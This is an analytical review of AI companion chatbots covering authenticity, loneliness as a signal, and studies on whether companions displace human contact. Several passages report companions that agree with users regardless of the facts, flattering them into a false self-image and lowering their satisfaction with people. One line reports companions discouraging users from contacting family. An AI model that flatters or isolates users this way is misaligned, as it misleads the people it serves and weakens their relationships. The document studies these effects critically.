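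DeGrazia considers an extreme case of this problem, in which a man called Chiang is brainwashed into wanting to burn books and torture intellectuals, and is sincerely grateful for it. DeGrazia accepts that if Chiang understands what happened to him and wholeheartedly embraces it, his new desires are autonomous. Bolt finds this hard to believe, and prefers the philosopher Insoo Hyun's condition that people's values are not their own if others have wrongly denied them reasonable alternatives available to people like them. Carol is far better off than Chiang in this respect, because she can phone her sister or ask a friend what they think. She would be closer to his position if her companion discouraged her from talking to them, as a few users in the Elon survey said theirs sometimes did.

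A simpler reason the creation account cannot rescue Carol's opinion of herself is that self-creation gives people some control over who they become, but not over what they have already done. If Carol decides to become patient and works at it, she may succeed, but wholeheartedly believing that she was patient last Tuesday cannot make it true.

The story account leads to the same verdict if it requires the story to be accurate. A companion could help Carol tell a coherent story in which everyone else starts the quarrels. She would then resemble Kadlac's example of a man who sincerely believes he is a dynamic basketball player but is mediocre at best. She presents herself to others as someone she is not, though she isn't lying.

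A companion that always agrees is sometimes right. If Carol really were patient, and her family had spent years telling her that she was difficult, the companion might help her see herself more accurately. But it would have called her patient either way, so its agreement is not evidence that she is. Bahar and colleagues found higher self-esteem in some users, but a self-esteem score cannot distinguish people who have finally recognised their good qualities from people like Carol.

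### How companions shape self-image

Leuenberger examines these effects in a *Journal of Applied Philosophy* article, *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), which she summarises in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*. She starts from the fact that other people do much to shape how we see ourselves. Someone whose friends laugh at her jokes may come to think she is funny. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) similarly treats the self as developing through interaction, and discusses companion chatbots as a technology that affects how people relate to themselves.

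Leuenberger sees several opportunities in AI companions. Their conversations are all about the user, which can prompt reflection much as a diary does. People can bring up matters that are embarrassing or traumatic, or that a friend would tire of hearing repeatedly, and may notice contradictions in what they say. Affirmation can make them more confident. They can also try out an idealised version of themselves, or a completely different character, without risk to anyone else. Joe, for example, might practise being someone who says what he wants.

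She also identifies these risks:

- **Poor feedback.** Companions seldom respond to cruelty with anger or rejection, so users may come to think that their behaviour is acceptable. A companion also knows only what the user tells it, which makes it bad at correcting self-deception.
- **Conflict between belief and experience.** A user may believe one thing about the companion and experience another.
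- **Shallow relationships.** Commitment, vulnerability and getting through difficult periods help to make relationships meaningful, along with the identities people build on them. A companion demands none of these.
- **Lost habits of empathy.** Users needn't consider a companion's feelings, and they may carry this habit into their dealings with people.
- **Dependence on a company.** The provider can alter or shut down a companion that has become part of someone's identity.
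- **Stigma.** Users may feel ashamed of the relationship, or find that others refuse to take it seriously.

Leuenberger derives both lists from common features of companions, not from measurements of what happens to users, and she says the effects will vary from person to person. The lists therefore show what could happen and why, but not how often. Stigma differs from the rest because it comes from other people's attitudes and would shrink if they became more tolerant.

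The same feature of a companion often supports both sides of the argument. A companion that never judges lets Joe speak freely, but it also lets Carol deceive herself. Leuenberger counts acting out morally transgressive scenes as safe exploration, but she also warns that a companion's tolerance may make cruelty seem normal. Being true to oneself isn't always good. Danaher points out in his discussion of Parens that a violent offender might regard his urges as part of his true self, and nobody should encourage him to express them.

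### A fault in the relief or in the design

Kramer proposed testing any enhancement by imagining a harmless way to achieve the same result and asking whether the result would still be troubling. Few people object when psychotherapy makes a melancholy person more cheerful, so he thought objections to Prozac should concern the means and not the end. The same test works for companions. Nobody would mind if Joe had confided in a cousin, or if Carol had become more confident because people who knew her well admired her patience. So if something is wrong with the help they got from a companion, the problem must be how the companion gave it.

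Parens's strongest example is a pill that makes people perceive intimacy where there is none. He thinks even honest enthusiasts for enhancement would find it troubling, and Bolt agrees that people with such "intimate" relationships would not be living authentically. These people lack real intimacy, so the example bears mainly on whether a companion's care is real. It doesn't show that the person who takes the pill has become someone else, and Joe's relief at having told the truth doesn't depend on an illusion of intimacy.

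Elliott reports that Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council, worried that drugs, unlike education, change people who play no part in the process. Carol does play a part, because she can read each reply and disagree with it. The fault is that she can't see how little the praise depends on how she has behaved. Similarly, if a teacher gave every essay top marks, pupils could read the comments but would learn nothing about their writing.

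The objection that companions make users less authentic therefore holds only when a companion gives them a false view of themselves by agreeing with them regardless of the facts. All three accounts support this narrower objection, at least if they require some honesty about one's past. Carol's relief still has value, because her evenings are less painful. But she may lose some of the comfort if she learns how freely the companion gives praise, and until then the praise may lead her to treat her sister worse.

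In *The Value of Authenticity for Meaning in Life* (2026), Leuenberger argues that when people act authentically, their meaningful actions are more fully their own and so add more meaning to their lives. On that view, Joe has more to gain from telling his father than from telling a chatbot. This gives him a reason to tell his father too, but it doesn't justify discounting the relief he has already had.

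Much of what goes wrong in Carol's case comes from the companion's design. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their companion is. This would help people who want to hear criticism, but Carol sees no need for any and might leave the setting unchanged. A better default would probably help her more. A companion can be warm without always agreeing. For instance, it could sympathise with Carol about the quarrel and then ask how her sister would describe it.

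Other limits may be harder to remove. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes that harms such as reduced autonomy have several causes, including training towards the wrong objectives and the digital nature of companions. Researchers still need to test these hypotheses, but the distinction matters because a company can change a companion's training more easily than its digital nature. However honest Carol's companion became, it would not have been at the dinner where she threw her napkin at her sister. A therapist wasn't there either, but can still help Carol, because a good therapist remembers having heard only one side and doesn't assure her that she was right.

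## Treating the symptom or treating the cause

Suppose that Joe and Carol both feel less lonely after a year with their companions, but neither has made a friend or grown closer to anyone. Some critics would object to this even if both companions had been perfectly honest. They think a companion treats a symptom and not its cause, like a pill for a man whose job is making him miserable. Their argument has four steps:

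1. Loneliness is a symptom, and its cause is a lack of human ties.
2. A companion relieves the loneliness but does nothing about the lack of ties.
3. It is a mistake to relieve a symptom and leave its cause alone.
4. So it is a mistake to relieve loneliness with a companion.

The third step is false as stated. Aspirin relieves a headache without treating its cause, but few people think taking it is a mistake.

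The first step is also too vague, because "a lack of human ties" could mean having few contacts. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a UK study of about 4,500 people who were lonely, socially isolated or both. Only about 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious shortage of contacts. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) likewise reports that loneliness depends more on the quality of people's relationships than on their number. So critics should say that the cause is a lack of close or satisfying relationships.

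### When relieving a symptom does harm

Relief from pain is good, so it is a mistake only if it costs the person something that matters more. Usually the danger is that they will miss out on treatment for the underlying problem. That can happen only under these conditions:

- The cause is treatable. If it isn't, there is no treatment to miss.
- The symptom prompts people to treat the cause. If it doesn't, they can be rid of it without losing anything useful.
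- Relief weakens that prompt or makes the cause worse. Someone who would have gone to the doctor just as soon without the pain loses nothing by taking a pill.

Relief can do harm by making the cause worse, even if the symptom wasn't prompting anyone to act. But it is worse than no relief only if the harm outweighs the benefit. For example, putting off the dentist by a day to get a night's sleep is probably worthwhile.

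An ordinary headache goes away within hours and rarely needs other treatment, so nothing is lost by taking aspirin. But taking painkillers for headaches on most days may make the problem worse, because frequent use can cause headaches.

Relieving pain can do harm when the pain would have led someone to get its cause treated. In appendicitis, a surgeon can remove the inflamed appendix, and pain sends most patients to hospital. If a man takes a strong painkiller at home and decides to wait until morning, his appendix may burst. Once he is in hospital and the surgeons have decided to operate, the same painkiller only helps him, because he no longer needs the pain to get treatment.

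In palliative care, doctors relieve the suffering of people with serious illnesses, often when no cure is left. A drug that dulls a dying woman's pain can't keep her from being cured if her illness has no cure.

An AI companion is therefore like a painkiller taken at home for appendicitis if three conditions hold: the user could find human company, loneliness would have driven them to look for it, and the companion stops them from looking. Many lonely people could find company, given time. Whether loneliness drives them to look for it is a question for psychology.

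### Loneliness as a signal

The University of Chicago neuroscientist John Cacioppo thought loneliness was a signal that evolved because it pushes people to repair their social ties, just as hunger pushes them to eat.

Masi and colleagues, who included Cacioppo, illustrate this with parents in hunter-gatherer times. Human children depend on adults for many years. Parents who felt no distress when separated from their children would have been less likely to stay close and protect them, so fewer of those children would have lived to have children of their own. People alive today would mostly descend from parents who found separation painful. Research suggests that loneliness is about half heritable, and Masi and colleagues think people inherit how much disconnection hurts them.

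On this view, most loneliness is mild and brief because it prompts people to seek out others, which relieves it. A child who misses her mother goes to find her, and the feeling stops. *Loneliness Across the Life Span* calls the urge to reconnect the "reaffiliation motive". In the University of Chicago's *Q&A*, Cacioppo compared loneliness to the reflex that pulls an arm away from something painful, and said, "You would not want to eliminate the temporary feeling of loneliness."

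Even if loneliness evolved for this purpose, it may not be good for the person who feels it. Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, even when those traits make people miserable. Cacioppo compared loneliness to the stress response, which helped our ancestors survive predators but now also makes people tense in traffic jams. The signal view therefore supports the critics only if what loneliness pushes people towards is good for them. This seems likely for most people, who want friends and enjoy having them.

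### Bloom's argument against AI companions

In a July 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*, University of Toronto psychologist Paul Bloom used the signal view to criticise AI companions. Pereira (2025), in *In the News*, reports Bloom's view that loneliness can get people to message a friend, accept an invitation or try online dating. Bloom added that it makes people try harder with the people already in their lives, for instance by controlling their moods and taking a real interest in others. If a companion removes the discomfort, people may stop making these efforts. He makes an exception for people who have little chance of finding human company.

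In the podcast episode *Will AI cure loneliness?*, Eagleman (2025) asked Bloom what loneliness is for. Bloom answered with a thought experiment in which someone alters your brain so that you never feel lonely again. You might welcome the change, but Bloom thinks you would then spend all your time alone, with no motivation to make friends or fall in love.

Bloom's argument is a good reason not to abolish loneliness, but companions do much less than that. In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, most of the relief from each conversation had gone by the next day. Relief that brief usually leaves a person still wanting company. The timing of the relief matters as well as the amount, so Bloom would have a stronger case against a companion that someone opens every evening at the moment they would otherwise have phoned a friend.

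He may also assume too quickly that only loneliness draws people together. People see friends because they enjoy their company, and many fall in love without being lonely first. Eagleman made a similar point in the interview, saying that people would still want to introduce a girlfriend to their friends and parents no matter how good chatbots became.

Bloom also argues that people learn from the difficulty of dealing with one another. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) quotes him as saying that people unlike ourselves "force us to extend and grow and get better". If you bore someone with a story, you may tell a better one next time, but a companion that praises every story doesn't help you improve.

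This argument doesn't depend on the signal view, since people could learn from friends even if they had never felt lonely without them. It also doesn't rule out companions that criticise. Eagleman suggested that young people could practise with a companion if it told them when a remark was hurtful. Bloom agreed that this would have helped him as an awkward teenager, but he worried that people might enjoy the practice more than the real thing. If they did, they would have less time for human company, which research on displacement examines.

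### When loneliness drives people apart

People who have been lonely for a long time often withdraw from others, whereas Bloom assumes that lonely people respond by reaching out. This is a good reply to Bloom, and much of it comes from Cacioppo's own theory.

Being cut off from the group was dangerous for our ancestors, so loneliness makes people watch for threats as well as look for company. *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on loneliness and work, describes how lonely people whose attempts to reconnect keep failing become over-alert to signs of rejection and start to expect it. They then withdraw or act defensively, which makes others less friendly and seems to confirm what they expected.

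Martin, an invented office worker, has been lonely for years. A colleague walks past his desk without saying hello, and he concludes that she dislikes him. In fact, she was late for a meeting. The next day he doesn't look up when she passes, and by Friday she has stopped greeting him.

Masi and colleagues describe several studies that fit this account. In one, researchers used hypnosis to make people feel more or less lonely. Feeling lonelier made them shyer, more anxious and angrier, and it lowered their self-esteem and their opinion of their own social skills. In another study, 134 students reported their mood and any conversation they were having at nine random moments a day for a week. Lonelier students had more unpleasant interactions. Bad interactions predicted a worse mood later, and a worse mood predicted bad interactions.

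If Martin's loneliness drives him away from people, relieving it doesn't remove a useful prompt to seek them out. The critics' first step, that his lack of ties causes his loneliness, also looks incomplete, because his loneliness is helping to cause his lack of ties. *Loneliness as Cause* takes up this possibility by treating loneliness as part of a system of variables, in which changing a cause would change its effects.

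Relieving loneliness might therefore treat part of its cause. Masi and colleagues suggest, based on the hypnosis experiment, that treatments that make people feel more connected could change how they see themselves and others, and so improve their relationships. But an AI companion may not produce the right sort of connection. Martin could feel fully accepted by a chatbot and still expect his colleague to reject him.

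### How well loneliness treatments work

Therapists already try to change how lonely people think. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a therapist might teach Martin to notice the thought that his colleague dislikes him and to treat it as a hypothesis, which he could test by saying good morning first.

Researchers compare such treatments in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Masi and colleagues pooled 20 randomized trials and sorted them by what each treatment tried to change. Two more recent reviews are larger: *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) covers 280 studies, and *What works to reduce loneliness* (Blodgett, Tiley and colleagues, 2025) covers 101 treatments. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* pools 16 trials, and *Digital bridges to social connection* covers treatments delivered through a phone or computer. The table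 shows how much lower loneliness was in people who had the treatment than in a comparison group.

| Review | Treatment | Studies | Reduction in loneliness (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masi and colleagues | Changing how people think about others | 4 | 0.60 |
| Masi and colleagues | Social support, including companionship | 12 | 0.16 |
| Masi and colleagues | More chances to meet people | 2 | 0.06 |
| Masi and colleagues | Social skills training | 2 | −0.02 |
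| *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* | All types | 122 | 0.50 |
| Blodgett and colleagues | Psychological treatment | 16 | 0.64 |
| Blodgett and colleagues | Social activities | 6 | 0.69 |
| *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* | All types | 16 | 0.65 |
| *Digital bridges to social connection* | Self-guided psychological programmes | 13 | 0.19 |

If scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale had a standard deviation of 10, the best treatments in Masi and colleagues' review would lower them by about six points, and social support would lower them by less than two. In the University of Chicago's *Addressing negative thoughts most effective in fighting loneliness*, Cacioppo concluded that good treatments mostly change how lonely people "perceive, think about, and act toward other people". He thought giving them someone to interact with mattered less.

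That conclusion rested on four trials, and the newer reviews support it only in part. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* also found that psychological treatment seemed to work best, and that effects were about as large one to six months later as right after treatment. But it rated confidence in its estimates as low or very low. In Blodgett and colleagues' review, social activities did at least as well as psychological treatment, and the estimate for psychological treatment was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

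*Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* found no significant effect at follow-up, and its trials varied enormously, with one reporting an implausibly large improvement of 8.81 SD. *Cognitive Distortions Associated with Loneliness* cites a more reliable figure from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hickin and colleagues, which found an average improvement of 0.43 SD from psychological treatment.

There is fairly good evidence that psychological treatment makes people moderately less lonely, and weaker evidence that it works better than helping lonely people meet each other. Its success doesn't prove that distorted thinking caused the loneliness, since a treatment can work without addressing the cause. Therapy may also work by getting people to see more of each other. But if it reduces loneliness at all, talking can do more for lonely people than distract them.

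That is encouraging for AI companions, which can talk at any hour and cost much less than a therapist. But most of them provide regular contact and companionship, which Masi and colleagues would class as social support. Social support had only a small effect even when humans provided it. This may partly explain why several weeks with an AI companion did so little for people in the longer trials.

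*Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* describes a trial that compared company with a more active treatment for older people who couldn't easily leave home. One group had friendly weekly video calls. The other had help setting social goals and planning how to overcome obstacles, including their own unhelpful thoughts. The second group became less lonely and more socially connected than the first.

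A companion could copy the second approach. If Martin said that his colleague hated him, it could ask what else might explain her behaviour and whether he would greet her tomorrow. A companion that tends to agree with its user might instead tell him that she sounded cold and that he deserved better. He would feel comforted but more convinced that people reject him, so the relief would make the cause worse.

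Software can probably do some of this work, but the self-guided programmes in *Digital bridges to social connection* reduced loneliness by only 0.19 SD, and almost all of the studies compared them with no treatment or a waiting list. A chatbot that can respond to what Martin says might do better than a fixed course of exercises, but we would need a trial to know.

Other software acts on the cause more directly. Bennett describes a study of 34 people over 50 who lived alone and used Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for at least half an hour a day. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose device could make video calls. One man used his to call his niece, whom he hadn't seen for a long time.

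### Relief as a source of strength

Critics of antidepressants also complained that the drugs did not address people's real problems. In *Worries about Psychotropic Medication*, a philosophical guide written in 2001, Perring (2008) considers a version of this complaint that blames rising depression on an alienating society. He regards it as largely an empirical issue that is hard to study.

Defenders of the drugs can answer that misery uses up the energy people need to change their lives. A man with a humiliating job may be too depressed to apply for another until he has been on Prozac for a month. Kramer's patient Tess, for one, did not settle for a bad situation when the drug lifted her mood.

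Eagleman suggests that companions might do the same, easing loneliness enough for some people to go out and meet others again. This reply is compatible with the signal view. How hard people try to find company depends on how much they want it and whether they feel able to look for it. A companion could weaken the desire slightly but raise confidence a lot, and the person would then try harder than before. This seems most likely for someone like Martin, who is held back by fear, and less likely for a sociable woman in a new city, who needs only a reason to leave the house.

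A drug for loneliness would raise the same questions. The Correspondent reports that researchers have considered allopregnanolone, a steroid the brain produces, and oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The newsletter calls the idea scandalous, mainly because it treats a problem with social causes as a fault in people's brains. Some loneliness researchers see more promise in combining drugs with psychological treatment.

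If such a drug removed the pain of being alone, Bloom's thought experiment would apply to it directly. But if it calmed the fear of rejection and left the desire for company just as strong, it would treat part of the cause, because Martin would still want to talk to his colleague and would now dare to.

A companion might work in either way, but it carries a risk that a pill does not. After taking a pill, Martin would still have to go to other people for conversation, whereas a companion provides conversation and so could give him less reason to seek them out. This may not satisfy people, though, since Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users for a while wanted someone to talk to more than the comparison group did.

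*This too shall pass?* (Oh, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for Bloom's side. Oh asked 256 US adults to recall a time they had felt lonely, then had them read either that emotions last or that they soon pass. Participants then chose between a film about friends travelling together and one about somebody travelling alone. Those who had read that emotions last were more likely to choose the film about friends, while the others leaned towards the solitary traveller. A second experiment, in which 305 people rated two dramas, had a similar result. Oh attributes these results to people feeling less need to do anything about loneliness when they expect it to pass.

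If a companion is always there to make loneliness pass, its users may come to see loneliness as just a feeling to get rid of. But Oh's study changed what people believed about emotions without making them any less lonely, and choosing a film about friends is very different from phoning a friend.

The objection therefore depends on whether relief from an AI companion actually reduces the effort people make to reach one another.

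## Whether AI companionship displaces human contact

Displacement is time or effort given to an AI companion that would otherwise have gone to people. Like relief, it depends on what would have happened without the companion. Ruth, the invented user, went from six hours a week with friends to three. If she would have lost the other three hours anyway because two friends had moved abroad, the companion displaced nothing. A student who sees his friends as much as before has still lost human contact to a companion if he would otherwise have started seeing them more.

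Time spent with an AI companion also may not come out of time with other people. Someone who chats with one for five hours a week might otherwise have spent those hours watching television.

### Displacement and its rivals

If a survey found that heavy users of AI companions see less of other people, displacement could explain it, but so could people turning to companions because they were already losing contact. A widower, for example, may download Replika because his evenings have become empty. Companions might even increase human contact, in which case heavy users would be more isolated without them.

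Researchers had a similar argument about earlier media. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, contrasts the displacement hypothesis with the view that media can strengthen people's relationships or make up for missing ones. Most of the evidence for the second view comes from technologies like instant messaging and social networks, which people can use to talk to each other. An AI companion has no person at the other end, so it could increase human contact only indirectly.

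An AI companion might encourage human contact by acting as what psychologists call a secure base, someone whose support gives a person the confidence to go out and try things, as a parent does for a toddler. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that college students in a six-week trial of a wellness companion came to feel less lonely and more connected to their university. But the review presents the evidence for companions as a secure base as tentative.

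In an experiment by Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. So AI can lead people to talk to each other, at least when they use it to plan a particular conversation. Using it for company may have a different effect.

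Human contact was also declining before AI companions became common. The same article describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded snippets of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28% in all. If companion users see less of others than they did a few years ago, their companions may have contributed little to the change.

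These explanations can all be true of different people, and displacement and reverse causation can both be true of the same person. For example, loneliness might lead someone to an AI companion, which then takes up evenings she would have spent with friends and makes her lonelier.

### What users say about their own lives

Some users think a companion has reduced their human contact. Xiao surveyed 843 Chinese people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the previous three months. They rated how much they agreed with statements such as one saying that AI now takes up some of the time they used to spend with friends or family. The average rating was 3.1 out of 5, near the middle of the scale. People who used the apps more agreed more strongly, and so did lonelier people.

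To answer such a question, people have to guess how they would have spent their time without the app. Xiao also asked participants how often they saw friends or family in person. Those who blamed AI for lost contact did see people less often, but the correlation was only −0.19, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect negative one. The correlation between companion use and in-person contact was −0.11. Some of these users may be blaming the app for a change that had other causes, or they may still meet friends as often but for less time.

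Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria began their study in the journal *Psychology & Marketing* with online comments by users of Replika, some of whom admitted to neglecting their friends (Petrova, 2026, *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*). Petrova's *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* quotes one who wrote, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends".

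The researchers then asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that responded with deep empathy, and half about one that gave more generic replies. Students who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to be in better psychological health afterwards but less connected to other people. In a second experiment, with 350 students, some imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their room through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. Imagining the chatbot in the room strengthened both expectations.

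The two experiments show what students expect companions to do, which may just be a common opinion about technology. Neither followed anyone who used a companion or measured anyone's friendships. The Replika comments are better evidence that companions displace human contact for some users, but people who write about an app online are not a representative sample of its users. The study therefore provides almost no support for the claim that chatbots "destroy" social ties.

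### A year of surveys in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months to see whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first.

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* that 979 people completed all four rounds of surveys. In each round, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so many of these people may not have thought of the chatbot as a companion.

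Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt, and the other was a broader measure of how socially connected they were. The results differed:

| | Single question on emotional isolation | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict more loneliness later? | Yes | Not significantly |

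Both measures suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only one suggests that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is more stable because it reflects how people see themselves, so she would expect a chatbot to affect it less. This is plausible, but it may also be that chatbot use has no real effect and the result for the single question is a fluke. Folk and Dunn caution against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory, so other studies need to confirm them.

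The researchers also asked about events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, since these might make people both lonelier and keener on chatbots. These events did not predict more chatbot use, so a sudden upheaval is less likely to explain the results, though a slower change, such as worsening depression, still could.

Even if chatbot use makes people feel more isolated, it may not do so by displacing human contact. Neither measure includes the time people spend with others. Someone might see her friends as often as before but feel further from them, perhaps because she now confides in the chatbot first.

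### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users about time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured three aspects of use: how large a part chatting played in people's daily lives, how much they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. Their well-being score combined six questions, including one about loneliness and one about support from other people.

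At the follow-up, people who used the chatbots more in any of these respects spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for in-person time, chatbot use was not significantly linked to well-being. One would expect this pattern if companions harmed people by displacing human contact.

The resulting drop in well-being would be very small, however. People whose daily lives involved the chatbots one standard deviation (SD) more spent about 0.17 SD less time with others, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 0.02 SD, or about 0.2 points on a well-being scale with an SD of 10 points.

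The study also can't show that chatbot use came first. The researchers compared use, contact and well-being at the same follow-up and had not asked about in-person contact a year earlier, so they don't know whether anyone's contact had fallen. Some people may have had few friends all along, while others' lives may have changed recently. For example, a man who started working nights in the month before the follow-up would probably see fewer people, feel worse and chat more with Character.AI.

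Among people with the same well-being at the start of the year and the same chatbot use at the end, use at the start was not significantly linked to well-being at the end. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the end was associated with slightly lower well-being. But if chatbots had been weakening people's friendships all year, one might expect earlier use to have its own link to later well-being, since people don't usually regain lost friends as soon as they stop using an app.

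The researchers tested how much timing mattered by estimating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The link between use and lower well-being was strongest when the estimate was closest to use at the follow-up, and it weakened as the estimate moved back towards the first survey. That could mean that current chatbot use takes up people's evenings, or that people chat more when they feel bad.

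Another problem is that 62.9% of the original users did not take part in the follow-up, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy Character.AI users were less likely to return, while people with low well-being were more likely to. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured. Average well-being was lower in the second survey, but this doesn't show that users became unhappier, because the two averages describe different groups of people.

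The study provides better evidence about how people's use changes. Those who chatted more at the start were more likely to confide in the chatbots and use them for company a year later. Among the 331 people who were still using them, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. So if companions displace human contact, they may displace more of it over time. But another 108 people, about a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up, had stopped using them.

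Zhang and colleagues add that displacement would affect people besides the user. If Ruth stops coming to supper, her friends lose her company too. A study that surveys only users will miss this loss, even if the users are content.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao and colleagues ran a randomized experiment to rule out reverse causation. The participants were 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group had to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

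Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the fourteen-day group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. During the experiment, this group also had more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18 SD), felt more supported by others, and reported spending more time socializing. The difference in socializing time narrowly missed statistical significance over the whole period, but it grew as the days went by. The group's mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

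In the fourteen-day group, about 8% said they turned to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. About 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

This is the best evidence so far that AI displaces human contact, but it has some weaknesses. Participants knew how long they were giving up AI for, and those who expected two weeks without it to improve their social lives may have reported that it did. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%). The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

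The result is only indirect evidence about AI companions because most participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Part of the human contact they regained came from many small exchanges, such as asking someone at the next desk a question.

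A companion might displace more contact than this, because it meets the same need that leads people to contact their friends. But it might displace less for someone like the nurse who chats at 3 a.m. She has nobody to phone at that hour, so taking away her companion would not give her more human contact. In the experiment, the effect on loneliness was no larger for people who spent more time with AI each day, although it was larger for those who had been using ChatGPT for longer. Perhaps the habit of asking AI first matters more than the hours spent with it.

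### As much contact but less satisfaction

Experiments that give people a chatbot have found little sign that they then spend less time with other people. In trials lasting three or four weeks, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in social health between people given Replika and people given word games, and Fang and colleagues found that the way people used ChatGPT had no significant effect on how much they socialized.

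In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters with an AI that agreed with them, and others with a neutral AI that presented several points of view. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but those with the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 SD).

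The researchers think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends and families. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points in the agreeable group, and a statistical analysis suggested that this narrower gap accounted for much of that group's lower satisfaction. In a separate test of 1,099 other people, a single conversation with the agreeable AI did not make them put more blame on the person they had quarrelled with. The researchers ran this test to check a different explanation for the lower satisfaction, which is that an AI that always takes users' side turns them against the other person in a quarrel.

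In an earlier experiment, the same team asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally discuss it with. Those who then talked to the agreeable AI were more likely than those who talked to the neutral one to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand. Displacement might begin this way if Carol, having told her companion about a quarrel, doesn't bother to phone a friend about it. But the researchers did not check whether people went on to have fewer conversations like this with other people.

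Shi and colleagues argue that such small choices can build on each other. Someone who gets a good response from an AI expects another, so she goes back to it and gives her friends fewer chances to help. They call this path dependence. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, the shift towards confiding in AI occurred in the group with personal topics and also among people who could talk about anything, whose preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%.

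People may say they prefer AI, however, and still see their friends as usual. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, the agreeable AI made people relatively more inclined to seek its advice but did not reduce the time they spent with others. Three weeks may be too short for a change to appear, since friends keep inviting each other to things out of habit. The experiment also compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one, so the lower satisfaction may result from how companies design their chatbots rather than from AI companionship in general.

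### A trial that would decide the question

The studies agree most on reverse causation. Folk and Dunn found on both of their measures that lonelier people later used chatbots more for company, so at least part of the link between companions and loneliness probably comes from who uses them. AI assistants in general also seem to displace human contact, since people who gave them up saw more of each other. Companions may plausibly have the same effect, and the Character.AI study is consistent with that, but no study has yet shown it. There is even less evidence that companions usually increase human contact. All the measured effects are small, though a small average could hide a large effect on a few people.

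The most useful next step would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' experiment with people who regularly use AI for company, randomly assigning half of them to give up their AI companions for several months. Researchers would measure everyone's contact with other people before the experiment, which Zhang and colleagues did not do, and throughout it, ideally with daily diaries or phone records as well as questionnaires. The diaries would also show how people who gave up their companions spent the extra time.

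If people without an AI companion saw more of other people than those with one did, companions would be displacing human contact. If they saw less of other people, companions would be increasing it. If there were no difference, the best explanation for the survey pattern would be reverse causation or a shared cause.

Such a trial would be difficult to run. Most people who use AI for company use a general assistant, and blocking it would also take away their help with work, making the result as hard to interpret as the one for ChatGPT. It would be better to let the assistant keep helping with tasks but decline to chat. Some users would also miss their companions badly, as many did when Luka changed Replika in 2023, so their behavior in the first few weeks might reflect that loss more than whether the AI had been displacing human contact.

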